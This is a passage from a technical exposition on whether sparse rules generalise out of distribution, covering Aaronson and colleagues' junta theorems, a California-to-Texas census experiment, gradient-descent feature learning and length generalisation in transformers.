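The model was a *logistic regression*, which multiplies each column by a coefficient, adds the results and a constant called the intercept, and converts the total into a probability. An *L1 penalty* on the sum of the coefficients' absolute values sets many coefficients to exactly zero. Larger values of the setting C weaken this penalty, so the model uses more columns. For each of 17 values of C, Aaronson and colleagues trained the model five times, each time on a different random 80 per cent of the Californians, and used the other 20 per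 cent for validation. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for high and low earners. The table gives some of the results, averaged over the five runs.

| C | Columns used | Accuracy in California (validation) | Accuracy in Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 10 | 84.2% | 83.3% |
| 0.001 | 42 | 86.3% | 85.4% |
| 0.005 | 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 0.015 | 311 | 87.7% | 86.5% |
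| 0.1 | 604 | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| 0.5 | 672 | 87.7% | 82.9% |
| 100 | 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

Accuracy in Texas peaked at 86.8 per cent with about 102 columns and fell to 77.3 per cent with about 702. Validation accuracy in California hardly changed over the same range, so the Californian data alone would not have revealed the fall.

For each column, Aaronson and colleagues also measured the largest difference in any event's probability between the two states. The maximum of these differences among the columns in use rose at around 100 columns, about where accuracy in Texas began to decline. They describe the result as an association that illustrates the theory. It doesn't verify the condition in Theorems 3 and 4, because they compared the columns one at a time instead of jointly and nobody knows which features the true rule uses. The maximum also tends to rise as columns are added, since a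 larger set is more likely to include one that differs greatly between the states.

The theorems would not guarantee the observed accuracy anyway. Suppose that no rule with about 102 columns does better than the one in the table, whose error is about 12.5 per cent in California and 13.2 per cent in Texas. Then opt is 12.5 per cent and λ is 25.7 per cent. If we treat balanced error as ordinary error, Theorem 9 allows an error of more than 38 per cent in Texas, even with perfect agreement on the relevant columns, of which there could be as many as 204 when k = 102.

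The fall in accuracy may also be partly due to how the experiment handled categories that occur in only one state. Aaronson and colleagues dropped the categories found only in Texas and filled the columns for those found only in California with zeros for every Texan. According to Ding and colleagues, the features of the five tasks include a state code and a local area code, which identifies a place only together with the state code. Most of the other features outside the recommended ten have few categories, so area codes probably account for most of the 424 extra columns. For a Texan, such a column either contains 0 or, if both states use the same code, refers to an unrelated place.

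Filling columns with zeros can shift the prediction for everyone in Texas. Suppose the intercept is −1 and the coefficients for Californian areas average +1. In California, the two roughly cancel out. A Texan whose area code matches no Californian column gets the −1 without the +1. If the total would otherwise have been 0.5, a 62 per cent probability of a high income, it becomes −0.5, or 38 per cent, and the prediction changes. The state code can have the same effect. It is the same for all Californians, so the training data cannot determine how to divide a constant between its coefficient and the intercept, as with the red pixel coded as 1.

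The results are consistent with this explanation. Going from 102 to 604 columns lowered accuracy in Texas by only 1.4 points. The other 8.1 points were lost over the last hundred columns or so, as the penalty became very weak. Between C = 5 and C = 100, accuracy in Texas fell from 79.0 to 77.3 per cent although the number of columns rose only from 701 to 702, so the size of the coefficients must have mattered there as well as their number. Accuracy in Texas also varied much more between the five runs when the penalty was weak, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point at C = 5 compared with 0.02 at the peak, even though the Texan data were the same every time. We would expect this if the Californian data left some coefficients almost undetermined.

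The zeros therefore probably contributed to the fall, but the published figures don't show by how much. Repeating the experiment without the location codes would help to answer this. Even if the zeros explained most of the fall, the result would still fit the theory, since a column that is 1 for many Californians and 0 for every Texan is the kind of feature on which the two distributions differ. But the result would then be weaker evidence that sparsity helps when the features mean the same thing in both places.

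One pair of states is also a small sample. Ding and colleagues trained income models on one state and tested them on the 49 others. Accuracy varied substantially from state to state, and they concluded that it could rise or fall.

Using fewer features is not always better, even in this experiment. The model with eight columns reached only 81.7 per cent in Texas, and the one with 604 columns did as well there as the one with 42. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024) compares models on 16 prediction tasks, each with data from several domains. For each task, the researchers trained some models on all available features and others on only the features they most strongly believed to have a causal influence on the outcome. The models with all the features were more accurate in both the original and the new domains in all 16 tasks. Their accuracy also fell less between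 domains, although this difference was within the margin of error.

This result does not contradict the theorems, which concern the number of features, not whether they are causes. But it counts against the idea that discarding features is a safe way to make a model carry over to new data. In Theorem 9, leaving out a feature that helps predict the outcome raises opt and λ, which can reduce accuracy more than the better agreement between the remaining features improves it.

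## What if nobody says which features matter?

Counting features makes sense only once somebody has fixed a list of them. Suppose one hospital records each patient's systolic and diastolic blood pressure, while another records the average of the two and the difference between them. Both records contain the same information, but the rule "at risk if the difference is above 60" uses two features at the first hospital and one at the second. With 1,000 features, a typical rotation of the axes turns a rule that uses one feature into a rule that uses all 1,000. The theorem about sparse rules then applies only if D′ equals D, although neither the patients nor the rule has changed.

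Aaronson and colleagues point out that the first layer of a neural network often mixes its inputs in this way. They argue that Occam's razor should not depend on an arbitrary choice of axes, so they also prove a version of their theorems that counts directions instead of features.

### Counting directions

A rule f on n numerical features is a *k-subspace junta* if

f(x) = g(Wx)

for some matrix W with k rows and n columns and some function g of k numbers. Each row of W defines a weighted sum of the features, and f depends on the input only through these k sums. In the blood pressure example, W is the single row (1, −1), and g outputs 1 if the number it receives is above 60. A k-sparse rule is the special case in which each row of W contains a single 1 and is otherwise zero.

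Let F be a class of k-subspace juntas that contains the ground truth f(x) = g\*(W\*x), and let h(x) = g(Wx) be the learner's rule. A is now the space spanned by the rows of W and W\*, which has at most 2k dimensions. Theorem 5 states that, for some constant C,

m ≥ C · (VCdim(F)/ε) · log(1/(δε))

training examples are enough to guarantee the following with probability at least 1 − δ. Every h in F that fits the examples errs on at most a fraction ε of D′, for every D′ whose projection onto A has the same distribution as that of D.

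The proof splits each input into a part in A and a part perpendicular to A. The perpendicular part contributes nothing to Wx or W\*x, because its dot product with every row of either matrix is zero. Whether h and f disagree therefore depends only on the input's projection onto A, and the rest of the proof is the same as for sparse rules.

Suppose the blood pressure monitors at a new hospital read 20 units too high, so a patient with 130 over 75 appears as 150 over 95. The distributions of both features have changed, so the coordinate version of the theorem (Theorem 3) does not apply. But the difference between the two readings is still 55. If the learner's rule also uses only the difference, say with a cut-off of 58, its error is the same at the new hospital as at the old one. If the monitors added 20 to the systolic reading alone, the difference would change and the guarantee would no longer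 hold.

Theorem 6 allows partial agreement. If the weight ratio on A is at least r, the sample size formula is the same with rε in place of ε. When no rule in the class is perfect, Theorem 10 gives the familiar bound (opt + λ)/r + ε.

Linear rules benefit most from this change. A linear rule that uses all 1,000 features is as far from sparse as possible, but it is a 1-subspace junta, so D and D′ need to agree on at most two directions. But one of them is the direction of the learner's rule, which may give weight to something that never varied in training.

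### A single wave that fits any labels

The theorem is useful only if F has a finite VC-dimension. Sparse rules met this condition because there are finitely many ways to choose k features from n. There are infinitely many matrices W, so the same argument does not work here. A simple g is not enough to keep F simple, as Aaronson and colleagues show with a counterexample (their Claim 1).

Let g be a fixed square wave, which outputs 1 if the whole part of its input is odd and 0 if it is even. A class that contains only this function cannot shatter even one point, so its VC-dimension is 0. Now let F contain every rule g(w · x), where w is a vector of length 1 in two or more dimensions. For the three points (2, 0), (4, 0) and (8, 0), only the first entry of w affects the labels, and the second can be chosen to make the length 1. A first entry of 0.101 in binary, which is 0.625, produces the labels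 1, 0, 1. Multiplying it by 2, 4 and 8 moves the binary point one, two and three places to the right, which gives 1.01, 10.1 and 101 in binary. The last digit before the point is the required label, because the whole part is odd if this digit is 1 and even if it is 0. The same method produces all eight labellings.

| Labels wanted | First entry of w | w · (2, 0) | w · (4, 0) | w · (8, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
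| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0.375 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0.625 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 3 | 6 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.875 | 1.75 | 3.5 | 7 |

Adding the points (16, 0), (32, 0) and so on extends the construction to any number of points, so the VC-dimension of F is infinite. Vapnik's sine curves also have infinite VC-dimension, for much the same reason. The problem can also arise in neural networks. Aaronson and colleagues cite a two-layer network that has infinite VC-dimension with only two neurons in its first layer, even though its activation function is smooth, bounded and always increasing.

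### The remedy and its cost

The square wave causes trouble because it switches between 0 and 1 infinitely often. A polynomial of degree ℓ in one variable changes sign at most ℓ times. Aaronson and colleagues therefore require g to be *semi-algebraic*, meaning that it depends only on the signs of t polynomials of degree at most ℓ, which a fixed logical rule combines into one label. The inside of an ellipse, for example, takes a single quadratic. Any classifier computed by a network with ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, also belongs to a class of this kind. Theorem 8 bounds the VC-dimension of the resulting subspace juntas by

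2 · (kn + t · C(k+ℓ, ℓ)) · log₂(12t(ℓ + 1)),

where C(k+ℓ, ℓ) is the number of coefficients in a polynomial of degree ℓ in k variables.

With n = 1,000 features, k = 3 directions and one quadratic, W has 3,000 entries and the quadratic has 10 coefficients, so 3,010 numbers determine a rule. The bound is 2 × 3,010 × log₂ 36, or about 31,100.

The proof treats these 3,010 numbers as coordinates, so each rule is a point in a space of 3,010 dimensions. For a fixed input, the label depends on the sign of a polynomial in these numbers. Its degree is at most 3, because each term multiplies one coefficient by at most two entries of W. Each input therefore defines a surface that separates the rules that label it 1 from those that label it 0. For the rules to shatter s inputs, the s surfaces would have to divide the space into at least 2^s regions. But surfaces of low degree can create only on the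 order of s^3010 regions, which is fewer than 2^s when s is large.

Without the restriction to three directions, a quadratic in 1,000 features has 501,501 coefficients. The general bound for semi-algebraic rules, Theorem 7, multiplies twice that number, about a million, by a logarithm. Treating every product of features as a new feature is more direct and gives a bound of about 501,500, which is still 16 times the bound for three directions.

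Learning still takes many more examples when the directions aren't specified in advance. With ε = 0.05, δ = 0.01 and a constant of 1, a VC-dimension of 31,100 requires about 4.7 million examples, whereas rules on three yes-or-no features need about 36,000. The gap widens as n grows, because the VC-dimension bound for sparse rules contains only the logarithm of n. With a million features, the bound is 446 for 3-sparse rules and about 31 million for quadratics in three directions.

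A better proof could not remove the bound's linear growth in n. Rules that output 1 when w · x is positive need only one direction and a polynomial of degree 1, but their VC-dimension is at least n. This is because, if n inputs each have a different feature equal to 1 and the rest 0, we can give them any labels by setting each entry of w to 1 or −1. The constant could probably be smaller. For linear rules on 1,000 features, Theorem 8 gives a bound of about 9,200, while the true VC-dimension is 1,001. Aaronson and colleagues list a tighter bound as an open problem.

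### Does gradient descent find the directions?

Theorem 5 doesn't give a way to find W, and Aaronson and colleagues also leave this open. Statisticians have long studied almost the same problem under the name *multi-index models*, in which a label y equals g(Ux) plus noise and U has only k rows. The label is usually a number rather than a yes or no. *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs in Learning Multi-Index Models via Harmonic Analysis* (2026) divides the task into recovering the subspace spanned by the rows of U and then estimating g on it. Recovering the subspace is the harder part when n is large.

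Recent theorems show that a two-layer network can learn which features matter through ordinary training. Each neuron in the first layer computes a weighted sum w · x and applies an activation function to it, and the second layer adds up the results. The question is whether training moves the neurons' weights into the relevant subspace.

Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent*, showed that a single gradient step on the first layer can be enough to find the features that matter. They assume that the inputs are *isotropic Gaussian*, meaning that the features are independent and follow the same bell curve, so the distribution looks the same from every direction. The label is a polynomial of degree p in k directions. They first subtract the best linear fit from the labels y. The gradient step then replaces each neuron's weights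 w with roughly a multiple of Mw, where the entry of M in row i and column j is the average of y · xᵢ · xⱼ.

Suppose y = x₁x₂. The only nonzero entries of M are M₁₂ and M₂₁, which both equal the average of y · x₁ · x₂, which is 1. One step therefore moves a neuron with random initial weights (0.03, −0.02, 0.01, 0.04, …) to a multiple of (−0.02, 0.03, 0, 0, …), removing all its irrelevant weights. This also works when the relevant directions are combinations of features, because the input distribution is the same in every direction.

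With limited data, the entries of M that should be zero contain noise. For m examples, the noise in Mw is about √(n/m) times the length of w. The useful part is about 1/√n times that length, because a random vector has only a small component in any given direction. The useful part exceeds the noise when m is above n², or a million examples for 1,000 features. Damian and colleagues' full requirement is on the order of n²k + nk^p examples, which is about 3 million for n = 1,000, k = 3 and p = 4 if we ignore constants. Kernel methods, which keep the first layer fixed, need on the order of n^p, or 10^12. Once the network has found the directions, it can learn another polynomial in the same directions by retraining only the second layer. This takes on the order of k^p = 81 examples, regardless of n.

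More gradient steps reduce the data needed to find the directions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit*, observe that each further step multiplies by M again. After T steps, the noise is smaller than the useful part if m is above about n^(1+1/T). For n = 1,000, that is about 32,000 for two steps and 10,000 for three. But too many steps make all the neurons point the same way, because if one relevant direction is half as strong in M as another, ten steps reduce it to about a thousandth of the other. The best T grows very slowly, like the square root of log n. With that choice, the network recovers the whole subspace from slightly more than n examples, which is close to the minimum for any method. The proof assumes the two layers are trained one after the other on separate data. In a small experiment with two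 relevant directions and an ordinary optimiser, the number of examples needed also came closer to n as n increased.

These theorems concern accuracy on D, but Theorem 5 also requires the learner's rule to avoid irrelevant directions. *Neural Networks Efficiently Learn Low-Dimensional Representations with SGD* (Mousavi-Hosseini, Park and colleagues, 2022) addresses this requirement more directly. With Gaussian inputs, the average gradient is a combination of the neurons' current weights and the relevant directions, so any irrelevant part must come from the current weights. *Weight decay*, which shrinks all the weights a little at every step, gradually removes that part because nothing replaces it. After T steps, each with a new example, its typical size in a neuron is on the order of √(n/T), or about 0.1 for 1,000 features and 100,000 examples. This holds for almost any g. In an experiment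 without weight decay, the neurons didn't converge to the relevant subspace.

If the irrelevant part were zero, A would contain only the directions of the true rule, and D′ could differ from D in any way along the other directions. In practice, a small part remains. A weight of 0.1 on an irrelevant direction does little harm within D, but it adds 5 to the neuron's sum if D′ shifts by 50 in that direction.

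A trained model's gradients also show which directions it uses. If f(x) = g(Ux), small changes to the input that are orthogonal to the relevant subspace don't affect the output, so the gradient of f always lies in that subspace. The *average gradient outer product* is a matrix that summarises the gradients at all the training inputs, and its main directions are those to which the model is most sensitive. *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022) reports that in each layer of trained networks, the matrix WᵀW, computed from the layer's weights W, is roughly proportional to the average gradient outer product. It also describes a *recursive feature machine*, which repeatedly trains a kernel method, computes the average gradient outer product and uses it to reweight the inputs. *Mechanism of feature learning in convolutional neural networks* (2023)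 finds a similar link in networks for images.

Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace*, explain part of this success by proving that the gradients of a fitted kernel method can reveal the subspace from far fewer examples than accurate prediction requires. If the label is a polynomial of degree 4 whose quadratic part already involves every relevant direction, slightly more than n² examples are enough to find the directions, while accurate prediction takes about n⁴. The inputs are uniformly random strings of 1 and −1. Their distribution changes under rotation, so the theorem also requires that no single feature account for much of the subspace. This excludes rules that depend on a few single features, which were the easy case for sparsity.

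### What the input distribution hides

*Spectral Gradient Descent Mitigates Anisotropy-Driven Misalignment* (2026) notes that most analyses of this kind rely on isotropic or weakly structured inputs. This is a serious limitation for OOD generalisation. The corner pixel in the photographs causes a problem only because it never varies in training. If it followed a bell curve independently of the animal, the training data would show that it doesn't matter. Correlated features also cause problems. If the label is x₁ and an irrelevant feature x₂ has a correlation of 0.9 with it, the average of y · x₂ is 0.9, so the first gradient step moves the weights almost as far towards x₂ as towards x₁.

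Without such assumptions, networks may still settle on a few directions, but not necessarily the relevant ones. In *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024) study two-layer networks that start from very small weights. They prove that, for general data, the neurons that matter early in training cluster around a few directions, however many neurons there are. These are the directions v in which the average of y · max(v · x, 0) is furthest from zero. In the pixel example, suppose the animal feature and the label are both 1 for a dog and −1 for a cat, and a red pixel is coded as 1. The directions are then (1, 1) and (−1, 1), which give the pixel as much weight as the animal.

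Even with well-behaved inputs, some low-dimensional rules are hard to find. The standard example is a *sparse parity*. Suppose there are 1,000 features, each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the label is x₁x₂x₃. No single feature or pair of features correlates with the label, so the matrix M is zero and the first step finds nothing. Just 34 examples are usually enough to identify the rule, but a learner would have to search through the 166 million sets of three features. Each wrong set matches a given label with probability one half, so the chance that any of them fits all 34 examples is about 1 per cent. The guarantee that Zhang and colleagues cite for networks needs on the order of n^L examples, where the *leap* L is the largest number of new features that the learner must combine before it sees any signal. Here L is 3, which means about a billion examples. The label x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃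 contains the same parity but has a leap of only 1, because the learner can find one new feature from each term once it knows the earlier ones.

Small changes to the problem can make a parity easy to learn. Damian and colleagues mention earlier work in which gradient descent learned parities because the data were unbalanced. If each feature is 1 with probability three quarters, for example, the label has a covariance of about 0.19 with each of the three relevant features and none with the rest. With Gaussian inputs, the size of x₁x₂x₃ varies and tends to be large when x₁ is large, so the relevant features can be identified from the square of the label, though not from the label itself.

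A suitable loss function can have a similar effect to squaring the label. For the polynomial z⁴ − 6z² + 3 in a single direction z, the matrix M is zero with the usual squared error. Damian and colleagues prove that polynomials with this defect can require on the order of n^(p/2) examples, at least for learners that use only average correlations with the label. Zhang and colleagues show that the Huber loss, which limits the influence of large errors, restores the signal for sums of such polynomials. According to them, *The Generative Leap* (2025) proves that efficient algorithms that may transform the labels first need about n^(s/2) examples, where s is at most 2 for every polynomial and for most other functions in common use. (The lower bound covers a broad family of algorithms but not all of them.)

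Zhang and colleagues' theorem excludes targets whose directions the network must learn in stages. *Spectral phase transitions in Gaussian multi-index models* (2026) cites newer work that recovers the subspace from nearly n examples in broader settings, including hierarchical ones. But there is still no general account of ordinary training, and *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) points out that existing analyses do not fully describe how standard training learns even a target made of two ReLU neurons.

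### Changes of description that are not linear

Subspace juntas answer part of Goodman's objection. If someone replaces the features x with z = Rx, for any invertible matrix R, then g(Wx) becomes g(WR⁻¹z), which still depends on k directions. Two learners whose features differ only by rotation, stretching or linear mixing therefore agree on which rules are simple.

They may disagree if the change is not linear. Suppose a patient counts as obese when weight divided by the square of height is above 30. In a record of weights and heights, this rule needs two directions because its boundary is a curve. If the record contains the logarithms of weight and height instead, the rule becomes "log weight minus twice log height is above log 30", which needs only one direction.

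Replacing x with the XOR rule's output z, as in Goodman's argument, is also a nonlinear change. If the animal x and the pixel y are coded as 1 or −1, z is the product xy. The change does not affect the number of directions, because the sum x + y alone determines xy (the sum is 2 or −2 when the product is 1, and 0 when it is −1), but it does affect which rules are linear. A linear rule can compute x but not xy from x and y, whereas from z and y it can compute z but not x, which is now the product zy. If a learner receives z and y and its class contains only linear rules, the class lacks the ground truth, and the learner could not discover this from photographs with red pixels.

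For real photographs, directions are not much more useful than single pixels. A cat may appear anywhere and at any size, so no small set of weighted sums of pixels is likely to distinguish cats from dogs. Some nonlinear computation has to produce better features first.

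## Are deep networks sparse in the way the theorems need?

Researchers use "sparse" for at least three properties of a network. Its output may depend on only a few input variables, most of its weights may be zero, or most of its units may be inactive on any one example. Aaronson and colleagues' theorems require the first property, which the other two don't guarantee.

A network can have sparse weights or sparse activations and still depend on every input feature. A layer of 1,000 units that reads 1,000 features has a million weights. Adding up the features takes only 1,000 of these, or 0.1 per cent, but the sum depends on every feature. Similarly, a layer with one unit for each of the 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no features has a single active unit on any input, yet it can compute rules that depend on all ten. A network's output can also be independent of an input even when none of the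 weights are zero. If one unit computes x + 5y and another computes x − 5y, their sum is 2x, which doesn't depend on y.

In the pixel example, counting weights hardly distinguishes the right rule from the wrong one. Once a network has computed the animal x, it can compute x XOR y as ReLU(x + y) − 2·ReLU(x + y − 1), which takes only two units and seven nonzero parameters. Both rules therefore count as extremely sparse in a network with millions of weights. A network with w nonzero weights can depend on at most w inputs, so having few enough weights would also limit the number of relevant inputs. But removing 90 per cent of a network's ten million weights still leaves a million, far more than the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR10 picture.

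### Few relevant inputs: transformers on longer strings

The census experiment varied the number of relevant inputs directly, but in a linear model. For deep networks, some of the most direct evidence comes from *length generalisation*, which is accuracy on inputs longer than those in the training data. This evidence mostly concerns *transformers*, the networks behind today's language models. A transformer reads a string of *tokens*, such as words or parts of words. Its *attention heads* compute weighted averages over the tokens so far, with weights that depend on the tokens and their positions. If the training strings have at most 50 tokens and the test strings have 500, D and D′ share no inputs, and the weight ratio over all events is zero.

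Golowich, Jelassi and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers*, propose that a transformer can generalise to longer strings than it was trained on if each output depends on a small, fixed number k of earlier tokens. In their model of the data, the tokens at k positions come from a fixed joint distribution and determine the label. The tokens at all other positions come independently from a background distribution. A longer string therefore has more background tokens but the same number of relevant ones.

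The learner is a simplified transformer. It gives a score to every set of k positions, makes a prediction from the tokens in each set, and averages the predictions, with much larger weights for sets with higher scores. With k = 1 this is a single attention head. The theorem has four main conditions:

- Some rule in the class has a loss of at most δ at every length.
- The scores depend only on the tokens and their relative positions, and the learner ignores any set that spreads over more than W positions.
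- The longest training length L is at least 4W. Since W is at least k, this means that k is at most L/4.
- The probability that the relevant tokens occupy a given set of positions changes by at most a factor η when the string becomes longer or the set shifts along it. This factor may grow with the length.

The rule with the lowest average loss on training lengths between L/2 and L then has a loss of at most η(L) · η(M) · L · M² · δ on strings of length M. Roughly, the bound holds because the relevant tokens fit into a short window, as does any group of tokens that a rule could mistake for them. Training strings contain such windows too, so a rule that makes these mistakes would also have a higher training loss.

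If δ is zero, the loss is zero at every length the theorem covers. Otherwise the bound is very weak. If the window is equally likely to be anywhere in the string, η equals the length, and for L = 50 and M = 500 the bound is about 3 × 10^11 times δ. Golowich and colleagues did not try to tighten it.

Locality is the least realistic condition. A common task for language models is to find an earlier occurrence of the last few tokens and repeat what followed it. The answer depends on only a few tokens, but the earlier occurrence may be arbitrarily far back. Golowich and colleagues prove that the condition can be removed with *position coupling*, which gives the same position number to tokens that belong together, such as the first token of a string and the last token of its reversal, so that they count as neighbours.

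In the main experiment, each string alternates between markers and bits. Exactly k of the markers belong to a special set, and the correct answer is the parity of the k bits that follow them, which is 1 if an odd number of those bits are 1. The transformers trained on strings of 20 to 50 tokens, with k ranging from 1 to a maximum of 4, 6, 8, 10 or 12. Training also skipped some position numbers at random, so that the training strings included numbers as high as those in the longest test strings.

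When the largest k in training was 8 or less, accuracy was nearly perfect up to 500 tokens for every k in that range. When it was 10 or 12, accuracy was nearly perfect at the training lengths, but on longer strings it fell as k increased. For k above the training maximum, accuracy fell rapidly even at the training lengths. These results broadly agree with the theorem, but they don't test its limit of L/4. That limit is 12.5 here, but each relevant bit also has a marker, so the answer depends on 2k tokens and the limit on k would be 6.

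The result supports the idea that relying on few tokens helps, but the rule is not k-sparse in Aaronson and colleagues' sense. Only a few bits matter in each string, but changing any marker can change which bits those are, so every position is a relevant feature. Golowich and colleagues' theorem also requires the background tokens to keep the same distribution, whereas Aaronson and colleagues let irrelevant features change in any way.

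In a second experiment, Golowich and colleagues varied the sparsity of a single task, computing the parity of all the bits in a string. The answer depends on every bit if the transformer computes it in one step. If the transformer writes down a running parity after each bit, each new output depends on only two tokens, the last running parity and the next bit. They also trained versions that wrote down the running parity only after every second, third or fourth bit, so that each output depended on three, four or five tokens. All versions were nearly perfect at the training lengths. On longer strings, the versions whose outputs depended on fewer tokens did better, even though they had to write more outputs, all of them correct.

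Golowich and colleagues also trained a model on ordinary English texts of 64 tokens and tested it on 128. Its *perplexity*, which is lower when a model gives higher probability to the actual next token, fell from 17.59 with 64 tokens of context to 14.74 with 128. A model trained on 128 tokens reached 14.49, so the first model got most of the possible benefit from the extra context. They then hid all but the five most influential of the 64 more distant tokens, and predictions were about as good as with all 64. But they chose those five by their effect on the probability of the correct next token, which favours helpful tokens. The same pattern appeared in the model trained on 128 tokens. This suggests that sparse dependence on distant tokens is a property of English text. It leaves open whether sparsity is why the first model predicted longer texts well.

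### Rules that are simple but not sparse

Some simple rules depend on every token. Changing any one symbol can change whether a string contains more a's than b's, but a short program can check this by counting both letters and comparing the totals. Researchers use *C-RASP*, a small programming language for such rules, to describe what transformers can compute. According to *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025), Huang and colleagues proved in 2025 that tasks with a C-RASP program permit length generalisation once the training strings are long enough. The proof assumes an idealised learner and doesn't specify how long they must be.

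Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, derive how long the training strings must be from the complexity of the program. Their learner sees the correct label of every string up to length N and returns the least complex program that fits. For programs with one layer of counting and constants up to about T, an N of order T² is enough. For a restricted class of two-layer programs, their bound is T to a power that grows with the number of attention heads. The majority rule depends on every symbol, but it needs only one layer and small constants, so short strings are enough to learn it. The parity of all the bits also depends on every symbol, but Golowich and colleagues note that transformers struggle to extend it to longer strings, so the number of relevant tokens cannot explain the difference.

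Without such restrictions, no general formula can give the required length for programs with two or more layers. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* by encoding equations as programs. Suppose one program always answers 0, and another answers 1 only if the string encodes a whole-number solution of x² = 61y² + 1 with y above zero, where the number of x's in the string equals the value of x. The smallest solution has x = 1,766,319,049, so the two programs agree on all strings shorter than 1.7 billion symbols. For other equations, nobody can tell in advance whether a solution exists or how large the smallest one is. If there were a computable bound on the training length, we could find out whether any such equation has a solution by checking all strings up to that length. But no algorithm can do this for all equations, as has been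 known since the 1970s.

The difficulty disappears if the transformer rounds its numbers to a fixed precision, as real ones do. Strings whose length is exponential in the program's size are then enough, and in the worst case some strings that long are necessary.

Izzo and colleagues base their bounds on properties of the transformer itself, including its weight sizes, numerical precision and vocabulary size. Their proof replaces any long string with a short one that has nearly the same effect. For instance, an attention head that averages over all tokens gives the same result for 600 a's and 400 b's as for six a's and four b's. If two transformers nearly agree on all short strings, they must nearly agree on long ones, even when their outputs depend on many tokens. The bound is impractical for language models because one term grows with the sixth power of the vocabulary size. For a vocabulary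 of 50,000 tokens, that factor alone is about 10^28.

These results assume that the learner sees every string up to some length. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, allow a random sample of N strings of up to K symbols. At fixed precision, a transformer without position numbers behaves like a machine that never returns to a state it has left. Any disagreement between the learned transformer and the true rule must therefore appear within some number C of state changes. For an alphabet of two letters, their bound on the error on longer strings is proportional to

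1 / (N · Pr[at least C heads in K tosses of a fair coin]).

With C = 10, the probability is 1 in 1,024 for strings of 10 symbols and 0.59 for strings of 20. Doubling the length therefore improves the bound as much as multiplying the number of strings by about 600. Doubling it again to 40 improves the bound by a factor of only 1.7, because most strings of 20 are already informative. The threshold also matters in practice. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues cite experiments from 2021 in which models with up to 3 billion parameters could not add 20-digit numbers after training on 15 digits, but had some success with 60 digits after training on 30.

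Together, the theorems are evidence against the claim that a rule must depend on few input variables to generalise to unfamiliar examples. They don't contradict Aaronson and colleagues, whose condition is only sufficient. Having a short program is a different kind of simplicity from depending on few variables, and Golowich and colleagues' parity experiments cannot fully separate the two, because a parity of fewer bits is also a simpler task.

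### Few nonzero weights

*Pruning* removes weights or whole units from a trained network, usually to reduce the compute it needs. A network that loses little accuracy when pruned is *compressible*. Earlier studies left it unclear whether compression conflicts with robustness to distribution shift or goes together with it. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found that raising the *learning rate*, which sets the size of the steps in gradient descent, can increase both compressibility and robustness.

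The researchers used data sets with a core feature and an easier shortcut feature. In one, each digit appears in its typical colour in 97.5 per cent of the training images, but colour is unrelated to the digit in the test images. They trained networks at different learning rates, usually until the networks fitted all the training data. They then measured accuracy on the test images and the share of it that remained after removing from 10 to 90 per cent of the units. Both measures tended to rise with the learning rate, until training became unstable. The result held for several types of network, including a transformer trained on photographs of faces. Measurements of which pixels influenced the output also showed that networks trained at higher learning rates relied more on the core feature.

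Barsbey and colleagues attribute the robustness to training images for which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Early in training, the network relies on the shortcut and misclassifies these images. Large steps make its outputs grow quickly, so it becomes very confident in its mistakes. Suppose there are two classes and 2.5 per cent of the images conflict with the shortcut. If the network's scores for the two classes differ by 1, the standard loss is 0.31 for a correct answer and 1.31 for a mistake, so the conflicting images contribute about 10 per cent of the total. If the scores differ by 5, the losses are 0.007 and 5.007, and the conflicting images contribute 95 per cent. The next updates then mostly correct the shortcut's errors.

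This explanation does not involve sparsity. The learning rate affects both compressibility and robustness, and the experiments don't show that needing fewer units makes a network more robust. The mechanism also needs some training examples that conflict with the shortcut. In the pixel example, no training photograph conflicts with x XOR y, so large steps would have no mistakes to correct. The greater reliance on core features is closer to what the theorems need, but Barsbey and colleagues measured how strongly features influenced the output, not how many the network used.

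*A Winning Hand* (2021) found that some pruning methods offer a particularly good balance of accuracy, robustness and compression. These methods look for a small part of the network that can do the whole task. This finding is better evidence for a link between few weights and robustness, but the theorems would apply only if pruning also disconnected irrelevant inputs from the network.

### Few active units

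Given an input, each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers called its *hidden state*. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (Jin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) measures how unevenly these numbers are distributed. Its main measure is the share of their sum of squares that comes from the largest 10 per cent. This share is 10 per cent for ten equal numbers and 50 per cent (9/18) for one 3 and nine 1s.

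In the last layer, the share was higher for harder inputs. In an open model with 7 billion parameters, it rose steadily with the difficulty of mathematics problems. In other models of the same family, it rose when Jin and colleagues added wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, contradicted facts the models had learned, or gave them longer texts. The pattern is clear only in averages over many inputs, and it is weaker in earlier layers. Difficulty also differs from distribution shift, since a hard problem may be of a familiar kind.

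To control what was familiar to the models, they trained transformers from scratch on artificial facts and rules. The table shows the largest model, with 1.34 billion parameters, after 2,500 training steps.

| Test questions | Accuracy | Share of the largest 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Facts from the training data | 81% | 45.7% |
| New facts that follow from familiar kinds of reasoning | 63% | 45.9% |
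| Unfamiliar combinations of rules | 38% | 46.2% |

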